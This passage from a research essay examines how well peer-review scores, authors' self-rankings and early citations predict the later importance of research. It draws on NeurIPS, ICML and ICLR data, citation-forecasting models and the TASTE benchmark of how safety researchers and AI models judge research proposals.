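| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The chance figures are for committees that each accept the same share of papers, a, at random. Two such committees would disagree on a share 2 × a × (1 − a) of the papers. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 percent on average, so they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of papers by chance. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. If NeurIPS had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed, compared with about 77 percent under random acceptance.

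Many of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and if we count those cases as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0 percent. When chairs later compared the two sets of reviews, they described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48 percent of their answers, and said the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

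Some authors put more effort into answering the more favorable set of reviews, which made the committees look less consistent than they were. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the set with the higher average score. This probably had a small effect on the disagreement rate, since only two of those papers were accepted.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. That is 8 percent less disagreement than chance would produce. Chairs also consider factors such as breadth of interest, so reviewers don't account for all of the disagreement. Still, an award or a featured talk is much weaker evidence about a paper than its prestige suggests.

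The correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between committees measures the reliability of the average score from about three reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula puts a single reviewer's reliability at about 0.3, close to the 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. The NIH reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' experiment agreed less with each other, but they had few weak submissions to mark down, unlike the NeurIPS reviewers.

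*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a more favourable estimate for individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that divides each score into the submission's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that submission. After they removed differences in harshness, half of the remaining variation was shared and half was personal opinion. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But the model's figure of 0.5 is for one reviewer, and the average scores of two groups of three such reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75. One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other in discussion, as NIH panellists did, so some of the agreement that the model attributes to a shared view of quality comes from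 the discussion.

### Citations seven years later

Since agreement between committees doesn't show that either is right, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often researchers had cited the 2014 submissions by 2021. They used the logarithm of the citation count so a few very large counts would not dominate the result.

They found all 414 accepted papers, and the correlation between score and citations was 0.05 (standard error 0.05). Of the 1,264 rejected papers, they traced 680, most of which had come out at other conferences or in journals, and for these the correlation was 0.22 (standard error 0.04). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

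Range restriction explains part of this contrast. Accepted papers come mostly from the top quarter of scores, where the scores differ less. If NeurIPS had accepted papers strictly by score, and the relationship between scores and citations were equally strong at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.30 for all submissions and 0.15 for accepted ones. The observed correlation for accepted papers is 0.05, but sampling error could produce a gap this large about one time in fourteen. So the data are also compatible with reviewers having the same modest skill at predicting citations at every score level.

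The correlation among rejected papers is also uncertain because Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of them. If most of these had low scores and no citations, including them would strengthen the correlation. On the other hand, a rejected paper with good scores was probably more likely to get into another respected conference, which would itself bring citations.

NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 were also asked separately whether a paper could have a major impact or was incremental. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, compared with 0.05 for the overall score, even though reviewers had only two options. That difference is not large enough to rule out chance, but it is still a reason to ask judges of AI safety research about importance separately from soundness. The two committees agreed less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about quality, so averaging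 more reviewers' answers might help.

The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and a paper easier to cite. A familiar topic could have the same two effects, since more reviewers would be qualified to judge the paper and more researchers would be working on related topics and could cite it.

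### Later results from ICLR

In larger samples of accepted ICLR papers, review scores correlate weakly but consistently with citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 between average scores and the logarithm of citations per month, for 4,920 accepted papers with at least one citation. Correlations for individual years from 2018 to 2023 range from 0.12 to 0.19. The overall correlation is almost exactly the 0.15 we would expect at NeurIPS from range restriction, which makes it more likely that the near-zero result for 2014 was partly due to chance.

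Including rejected papers gives much higher correlations, but these are harder to interpret. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a rank correlation of 0.46 between scores and citation rates for all ICLR 2020 submissions. Most of that correlation came from a sharp divide between accepted and rejected papers, which the paper attributes to the publicity that accepted papers get at the conference. Some of the divide presumably reflects quality, since acceptance depends on the scores. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores also tend to get more citations, which publicity from acceptance can't explain. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found this pattern at ICLR, and Cortes and Lawrence found it at NeurIPS.

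Review scores did better in a small recent sample. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 ICLR papers by their human review scores. The top ten included five of the 13 most cited papers, when chance would give one. This count is very noisy because it depends on only 13 highly cited papers. The analysis also left out papers that had no citations or lacked the identifier used to look them up.

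The citation data may explain part of the difference between studies. An earlier dataset recorded 57 percent of papers as uncited after a year, while a newer dataset of nearly the same papers recorded 8 percent. Errors that large would hide most of a real relationship between review scores and citations.

Citations may also be the wrong test of whether reviewers recognise original work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured disruptiveness, the extent to which later researchers build on a paper instead of the work before it. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3 percent compared with 9.5). These results can't show whether reviewers are unable to recognise disruptive work or the measure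 is too noisy to detect it, especially for papers only a year or two old.

Evidence is also mixed on whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of promise. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* found that highly cited papers tended to have more divided scores. But *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that neither the spread nor the average of a paper's scores predicted its disruptiveness. These data give little support for deliberately funding controversial proposals.

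No analysis of this kind seems to have focused on AI safety papers, and results from machine learning as a whole may not apply to them. When *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* split the 2023 papers by field, the correlation was stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. ICLR's reviews are public, so researchers could study safety papers separately. They would need about 350 accepted safety papers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

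### Authors who ranked their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but asking them for scores would give them a reason to rate all their papers highly. Asking them to rank their own papers avoids this, because moving one paper up means moving another down. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rankings predict citations.

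In January 2023, just after the ICML deadline, the researchers emailed all 18,535 submitting authors, who had 6,538 submissions between them. They asked those with several submissions to rank their papers by quality, and 1,342 did so, covering 2,592 papers. The researchers later counted each paper's citations over the 16 months from 23 July 2023. After removing papers whose titles or authors did not match the citation database, they had 1,527 papers ranked by 797 authors.

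Papers that an author ranked first averaged 19.99 citations, about twice as many as those ranked last. The ratio was similar for accepted and rejected papers. The researchers made the same comparison using each author's highest- and lowest-scored papers, with these average numbers of citations:

| Papers sorted by | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
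| Author's ranking | 27.36 | 13.82 | 12.41 | 6.36 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.58 | 17.64 | 9.99 | 9.15 |
| Reviewers' initial scores | 23.62 | 18.18 | 9.98 | 8.70 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence is good for rejected papers. Among these, the papers that authors ranked highest had almost twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, while papers with high and low review scores hardly differed in citations.

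For accepted papers, the conclusion is less certain because it depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but it received a lower final score than their other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to both the average for top-ranked papers and the average for low-scored ones. If only one of its authors is in the data and that author's other papers had few citations, leaving that author out would shrink the gap for self-rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and widen the gap for final scores from 7.9 to about 11. Neither measure is clearly better for less extreme papers. When accepted papers are sorted by either self-ranking or final score, a quarter of the top group had at least 21 citations and a quarter of the bottom group had at least 15.

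The doubling is also in average citations, which a few highly cited papers pull upwards. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author ranked it first and 6 if its author ranked it last. For rejected papers the medians were 3 and 2.

Su and colleagues emphasize the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14 had the highest initial score among an author's submissions. A difference of three papers could easily be chance. An author with two papers must rank one first, so random rankings would also have put half or more of the 22 first.

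### What authors know

The researchers think authors understand their work's originality and long-term promise better than hurried reviewers do. Authors may also have more ordinary advantages, such as knowing which experiments barely worked and which project they intend to continue. Papers that authors ranked low among their own were more likely to have been rejected by an earlier conference, so some authors were probably repeating what previous reviewers had told them. More than a quarter of the submissions were online as preprints before the deadline, so their authors could see how other researchers reacted.

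An author's preference could also cause citations instead of predicting them. Authors might cite their favourite papers more often in their own later work, but the pattern remained among the 649 authors left after Su and colleagues removed these self-citations. Authors might also post their favourites online earlier, giving other people longer to cite them. But top-ranked papers were posted only four days earlier on average than bottom-ranked ones (4 March 2023 versus 8 March), a difference too small to matter.

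Promotion is harder to rule out. Top-ranked papers already had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones in the two months after the conference opened. The researchers argue that publicity at the conference could not have produced new papers that quickly. That is reasonable, but many authors had posted their work months earlier and could have been promoting it since then. Top-ranked papers also had more than twice as many stars on GitHub, where programmers mark code they like. This helps show that the result is not limited to citations, but publicity attracts stars too.

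Each author ranks only their own papers, so a self-ranking also can't show whether one team's best paper is better than another team's worst. Grantmakers and hackathon judges usually have to choose between teams, but they could still ask applicants with several proposals which one they would most like to pursue.

### Whether authors would stay honest

The 2023 rankings had no effect on acceptance, so authors had little reason to lie. A conference that let rankings affect acceptance would need rules that give authors a reason to be honest. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) describes one proposal, the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the review scores as little as possible to match the author's ranking. Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with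 their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

These adjustments do reduce noise. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took one review of each paper at random and treated the average of the others as the truth. Adjusted scores came closer to that average than raw scores did. This shows that authors can help predict what other reviewers will think, but not that they can help predict a paper's importance.

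In theory, authors do best by ranking their papers honestly, but the proof assumes that each additional point on a paper's score is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A fixed threshold for acceptance violates this assumption, since additional points above the threshold are worth nothing. For example, a conference might accept papers with an adjusted score of 6 or more, and an author might have one paper with an 8 and another with a 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, so only the stronger paper gets in. If the author claims that the weaker one is better, both scores become 6.5 and both papers get in.

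In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this problem seriously and discuss several others that their critics raised. Authors might favour their first-author papers, or help a student who is about to graduate. Because the conferences are annual, authors could also learn how to manipulate the system. Conferences rarely apply a strict threshold, which reduces the incentive to cheat but does not remove it.

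ICML therefore gave the rankings a limited role in 2026. If the adjusted score is far from the original, ICML tells the area chair that the paper may need another look, but not whether the author's ranking would raise or lower the score. The chair can then find another reviewer or re-read the existing reviews. Ranking is optional. Only about a quarter of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission, but 77 percent of papers had at least one such author. The organisers are also running a randomised experiment, which should provide better evidence on whether authors rank honestly than a survey without consequences.

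### Papers that journals rejected

In the best-known study of rejected papers, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*, in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that 808 were eventually published somewhere, and that the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

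The rejections are less damning than they sound because the journals rejected almost everything. The 62 manuscripts they accepted were only about 8 percent of those that were eventually published. If the journals had chosen at random, there would have been about a one in three chance that they accepted none of the top 14. The 12 rejections without review are also unremarkable, since over 70 percent of all the manuscripts were rejected without review by at least one of the journals. Some of the 14 may have been good papers that belonged in a specialist journal. The result is a little disappointing for anyone who expected editors to recognise future successes, but it does not show that editors avoid them.

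The rest of the study is more favourable to the journals. Rejected manuscripts generally had fewer citations than accepted ones, and those that editors rejected immediately had fewer than those sent to reviewers. Manuscripts with better reviews also tended to have more citations, but Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, notes that this correlation was weak among the 89 manuscripts rejected after review. Among the 40 accepted after review, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

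Publication in a famous journal can attract citations, so a fairer test compares papers that appeared in the same place. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected manuscripts with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts had about 40 percent as many citations on average, which suggests that the earlier rejection helps predict citations beyond what the later journal's prestige predicts. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* studied a single journal, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Papers the journal published averaged 34.4 citations, while those it rejected and other journals later published averaged 13.7.

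Clancy also describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better reviews were more likely to become highly cited, even if the journals rejected them. By contrast, a study of 167 articles from the *American Sociological Review* found no significant relationship between reviews and citations. This may be partly because the sample was small and included only published articles. The reviewers also mostly discussed whether the argument was sound and rarely commented on the choice of topic, so they may not have been trying to predict influence.

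Stories about famous papers that reviewers rejected are weaker evidence than any of these studies. In 2014, for example, NeurIPS rejected a paper that now has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. People tell such stories because the papers later succeeded, and nobody collects stories about the thousands of rejected papers that deserved rejection. Reviewers would often reject important papers even if they had some skill at judging them. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with a paper's eventual importance and a conference accepted the top quarter by score, it would reject about 45 percent of the most important 1 percent of submissions.

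## Early citations as a sign of later influence

Studies that compare reviewers' judgments with later citations usually stop counting within a few years. The ICML self-ranking study stopped after 16 months and the NeurIPS one after seven years. Such studies rely on two assumptions, that early citations show which papers will be influential in the long run and that this influence is related to importance. The first assumption is easier to test, because physics journals have citation records going back more than a century.

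### How citations accumulate

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, explain a paper's citation history with three factors. Papers with many citations are easier to come across, so they attract more. Papers also age, as later work absorbs their ideas. Finally, papers differ in fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. At any moment, a paper's chance of another citation is proportional to its fitness, multiplied by its citations so far, multiplied by an ageing factor. Over time, this adds up to

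citations by time t = 30 × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, and 30 stands for the average length of a reference list. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. μ sets when the citations arrive, and σ sets how spread out they are.

Once Φ reaches 1, a paper's total citations depend only on its fitness. A paper with a fitness of 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and one with a fitness of 3 ends up with about 573, or 11 times as many. When Φ is 0.5, they have about 19 and 104, a ratio of only about five. If papers age at the same rate, early counts therefore rank them correctly but understate how far apart their totals will be.

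Early citation counts are less reliable because papers age at different rates. Wang, Song and Barabási took papers with five to nine citations after two years from three journals, and found that their totals later diverged. Papers with a fitness (a parameter in their model) near 1 gained citations at different rates at first but had similar totals after 20 years. Some of that convergence is expected, because the researchers estimate fitness from the citations themselves and the model has no independent measure of a paper's quality.

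### How much data a forecast needs

The researchers forecast each paper's citations by fitting the model's three parameters to its citations from the first five or ten years. They tested this on 4,492 physics papers from the 1960s, all with at least ten citations in their first five years. Thirty years after publication, the citation counts of 93.5 percent of the papers were within two standard deviations of the forecast. (The article's text gives this figure for five years of data, while a caption gives it for ten.) About 95 percent should fall in that range if the errors are normally distributed and the model estimates its uncertainty correctly. The result therefore shows that the stated uncertainty was about right, but the forecasts could still have been imprecise.

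Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got absurd estimates for 14.75 percent of papers, including fitness values above 10. A fitness of 10 implies more than 660,000 citations. They also found that using a paper's early citation count as the forecast worked better than the model. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators replied that overfitting, which standard methods prevent, caused the absurd values, and that their model beat the early-count forecast even without those methods.

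A later, longer test supports each side for different papers. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) used the first ten years of citations to 4,669 physics papers to forecast their totals after fifty years. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. For the 36 percent that faded fastest, the best forecast was that they would get no more citations. The model gave the best forecasts for the other three groups, but in the slowest group it was off by about 40 percent on average. That group contained only 8 percent of the papers, but about 60 percent of them finished among the most cited tenth, making up nearly half of it.

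Reia and Fontanari conclude that counts from the first five years or so are no basis for judging a paper's importance. This is fair for two-year counts, which hardly differed between the groups, but too strong for ten-year counts, because the slowest group already had the highest median by then. Even a forecast that is off by 40 percent can distinguish a paper that will get 500 citations from one that will get 50.

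These methods are of limited use to a funder of AI safety research. In late 2026, only papers from 2021 or earlier have five years of citations, and funders mostly want to know about newer work. The requirement of ten early citations also excluded about four-fifths of the papers in the journals that Reia and Fontanari studied.

### Papers that wait for decades

The model can't predict a revival caused by events elsewhere. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs, which drew far more citations four decades later, when network science emerged.

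Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that were rarely cited at first and heavily cited much later. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual count from the line's value and divide the result by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero). They add these up to get the paper's "beauty coefficient". A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0. A paper with no citations until five years after publication, when it gets ten, scores 20.

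The highest-scoring paper was a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption, whose citations rose sharply around 2002. Citations of Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics rose sharply around 1994. About 80 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Early judges from a paper's own field could hardly be expected to foresee that outside interest.

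Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, because scores measuring it form a continuous range with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare and says that papers with many citations commonly get most of them within three to five years. The two views are compatible. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1 percent, and a paper with no citations until its seventh year could reach that score by getting 12 that year. Delays of several years are therefore unusual, and delays of several decades are extremely rare.

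Some papers were influential long before their citations rose. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introduced principal component analysis, but the paper's citations didn't rise sharply until around 2002. Statisticians had already been using the method for decades, so the late rise partly reflects a change in whom researchers credit.

### Novel papers

A delay of a few years is a more practical concern and seems to affect novel papers in particular. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11 percent of about a million papers from 2001 did so, according to their summary for VoxEU. They called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top 1 percent of its field on a score that gives more weight to combinations of distant journals.

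After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most cited 1 percent, but in the first three years they were less likely to be in that group. Moderately novel papers were at a disadvantage for up to five years and had a clear advantage only after nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with 18 percent lower impact factors, and their citation advantage came entirely from other fields.

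The long-run advantage of highly novel papers is small in absolute terms. If 1 percent of ordinary papers become big hits, about 1.4 percent of highly novel ones do, so novelty alone is a weak predictor of which papers will succeed. Grant reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Because citations to novel papers are delayed, reviewers with that habit would look more accurate in a two-year follow-up than in a ten-year one.

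The measure may not work well for AI safety. Many of the sources cited in the field are preprints and forum posts, which have no journal. A paper can also introduce a new idea while citing only familiar sources.

### Early citations as evidence about people

Funders also use early citations to decide which researchers to support. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in their sequence of papers. Most physicists published it within about 20 years of their first paper, but only because they published the most papers in that period. Shuffling the order of each person's papers produced the same pattern.

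In the researchers' model, success still depends partly on the scientist. A paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p, where Q belongs to the scientist and p varies randomly from paper to paper. Q stayed stable over a career for about 95 percent of the physicists. But by the model's estimates, Q accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation between papers (on a logarithmic scale). A funder therefore learns about as much about a scientist from one paper as about a proposal from a single reviewer at the least consistent of the Norwegian funders. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three papers has a reliability of about 0.40. The average of 20 has a reliability of about 0.82, but someone applying for a first AI safety grant rarely has that many.

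The sample leaves out physicists who gave up after a weak start, so it can't show how well early papers predict who will last. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a constant Q does not capture how impact changes within a career. If people have periods of unusually good work, their latest papers may predict the next one better than their whole record does.

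### What citation counts miss in AI safety

Even a perfect forecast of citations would leave out much of the field's work. Citation databases cover forum posts poorly and work inside AI companies even less well, because much of that work is never made public.

Collections built specifically for AI safety can have the same problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out roughly 3,000 on safety. By its own account, this method under-represents blog posts and favours work connected to the starting papers. A paper that opened up a new topic could be missing because it had little reason to cite three of the starting papers.

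That collection now has close to 4,000 papers, and its growth makes raw citation counts misleading. If the number of safety papers doubled every two years and their reference lists were all the same length, a 2024 paper would get four times as many citations in its first two years as an equally influential 2020 paper. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's count by the average for its field and year, as Sinatra and colleagues did outside physics.

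But this requires deciding which papers belong to the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mapped 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics together, fewer than the other collection has for safety alone. A paper on a small theoretical topic could have few citations compared with safety research as a whole but many compared with other papers on the same topic.

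The creator of the larger collection also suspects, without having measured it, that most of its papers are not substantive because academics write them to earn citations from other academics. If so, a high citation count may mostly show that a paper was useful to people writing more papers.

### Counting links between posts

Under each LessWrong post, the site lists other posts that link to it, so anyone can count these links as they would citations. Linking to a post takes more effort than voting on it and often shows that someone used or disputed an idea in the post. Posts also keep gaining links for years, while they get most of their karma when they are new.

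The counts need cleaning before they can serve as an outcome measure. Authors often link to their own earlier posts, especially in a series, and many links only point to the definition of a term. A fair comparison would exclude self-links and count over the same period for every post, such as its second and third years. Even then, posts with high karma have more readers who might link to them. A post that persuaded a company to change its training methods would still score zero if nobody on the site linked to it.

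### Learning from human preferences

The clearest example of the difference between citations and use is a method that most chatbot users have unknowingly encountered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train AI systems on tasks whose goals are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to earn high scores from that model. The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions.

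The paper appeared in June 2017, and other researchers soon built on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives examples from games in 2018, robotics and language models in 2022, image generation in 2023 and music in 2024. OpenAI made language models trained with the method the default in its service for programmers only in January 2022, and released ChatGPT that November.

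A forecast based on the paper's first five years of citations would have used data only up to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The forecast would probably have been too low, because the model of Wang, Song and Barabási does not account for a surge of interest caused by a new product. The paper's largest effect came in an area its experiments had not covered, as is true of many sleeping beauties, although the paper was not one itself.

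By March 2026, Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by their influence, placed "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" 15th among papers from NeurIPS 2017. That is an excellent result among several hundred papers, but it seems low for a method that shaped products used by hundreds of millions of people. One reason is that some researchers who use the method cite only later papers, which doesn't add to the 2017 paper's count. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which uses the same basic method, has 18,387 citations according to *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, a page of conference statistics.

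Scientific citations and practical use can also come at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition separately in papers and in patents for about 850,000 biomedical articles. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.09, so a long wait for scientific citations barely predicts how long inventors will take to notice a paper.

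The human-preferences paper eventually got both citations and adoption, but one famous success can't show how often the two go together. Its adoption also doesn't show that it made AI safer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends having worked on the method and argues that it contributed little to AI companies' commercial success, since training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well. A commenter disagrees, crediting the method with most of ChatGPT's success, and guesses that ChatGPT sped up AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

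OpenAI also improved the underlying model between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the commenter exaggerates in treating the method as nearly the only difference. But if the method sped up dangerous capabilities more than safety overall, a judge who gave the 2017 proposal a low safety score would have been right. A follow-up that measured outcomes by citations, or even adoption, would count that score as a serious mistake.

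## Experiments in which proposals are judged before the work is done

Experimenters can ask several people to score the same proposals, and can pay researchers to carry them out regardless of their scores. Anyone who follows up real projects has to wait years for citations or adoption, and learns little about the proposals that nobody funded.

### How far safety researchers agree

The experiment closest to AI safety funding examines how far judgments of proposals agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to build a test of research judgment for AI models, and needed human judgments for comparison. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals for four-month projects. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals in answer to 45 research questions, most of which it had derived from real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship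 programme.

The overall score ran from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four researchers scored the same three proposals and stated their confidence. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

People who have just talked to each other tend to agree, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

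| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result is that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent, but this compares all judgments before the discussion with only the confident ones after it. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent, so discussion did not bring the two pairs closer together. The recreated NIH panels showed the same pattern.

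Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 percent before discussion to 68 percent after, but with only 70 comparisons before and 58 after, the rise could easily be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of those 58, and that person's agreement with the other pair was 62 percent, barely above the 59 percent for all their solo judgments. Discussion may still help people who end up confident, but it would take a larger experiment to tell. Averaging confident researchers' first scores with their partners' gave 57 percent agreement, so any real gain came from what the partners told each other rather than from pooling two opinions.

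A simple formula converts this kind of agreement into reliability. If scores are normally distributed and two judges' scores have a correlation of R, the chance that they put two random proposals in the same order is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(R) ÷ π.

Agreement of 53 percent gives an R of about 0.09, though sampling error alone would allow anything from zero to about 0.25. The NIH reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' experiment did about as badly, at 0.08. Both groups judged proposals that had already been selected. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and only three passed several rounds of filtering before the researchers scored them. About 72 percent of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3.

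### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
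| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, which more time and clearer writing could reduce. Different expectations about facts are harder to resolve in a meeting, but running the experiment would often resolve them. Experiments can't settle how much weight to give novelty, so a funder has to decide that and tell its reviewers.

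### From noisy scores to a benchmark

To get a cleaner set of judgments, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, models must name the proposal that the researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77 percent of these preferences. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the other pair of researchers, then checked whether the first researcher had preferred the proposal with the higher score. They used this method because the two proposals in most pairs answer different questions, so often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both. Counting only cases in which another researcher had scored both proposals gives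 83 percent, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

Agreement falls to about 70 percent without the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each. The team chose its thresholds for confidence and score gap partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data, which tends to inflate the result. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, so a model that did well would mostly be matching their taste.

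### How AI models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Scores ranged from 41 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60 percent for Fable 5. Kimi K3 got 59 percent, Grok 4.5 got 58, Claude Opus 5 got 51 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.

Random guessing would produce almost exactly this spread. If 19 models guessed on every pair, the best score would be about 60 percent on average and the worst about 40. The ranking is therefore very little evidence of which models judge better.

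There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 60 percent at the highest. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, its accuracy was 69 percent when it could see the questions, a result unlikely to come from luck. But on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, its accuracy was only 31 percent. The models' explanations suggest that they often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, against their instructions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

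The models' 60 percent also compares less badly with the researchers' 77 percent than it seems to, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Before discussion, confident researchers who scored two proposals at least two points apart agreed with the other pair of researchers 46 percent of the time when the proposals were on the same question and 59 percent when they were on different questions. So the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, but not clearly worse than researchers working alone.

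All 19 models came out before August 2026, and newer ones may do better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill, designing a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and compared models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result can't substitute for a TASTE score, because a model designing a series of experiments gets quick feedback from each one before choosing the next, which it doesn't get when choosing between proposals.

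### Agreement without outcomes

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so TASTE contains no information about which would have succeeded. A model that scored 100 percent would be predicting the preferences of ten researchers. All ten came through MATS or Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, and people who learned the field in the same places may make the same mistakes.

Low agreement does limit accuracy, though. One researcher's first score has a reliability of 0.09, so by the attenuation formula its correlation with a proposal's real importance could be at most 0.3, even if the researcher's underlying taste were perfect. Raising agreement raises this limit but does not by itself make the scores more accurate.

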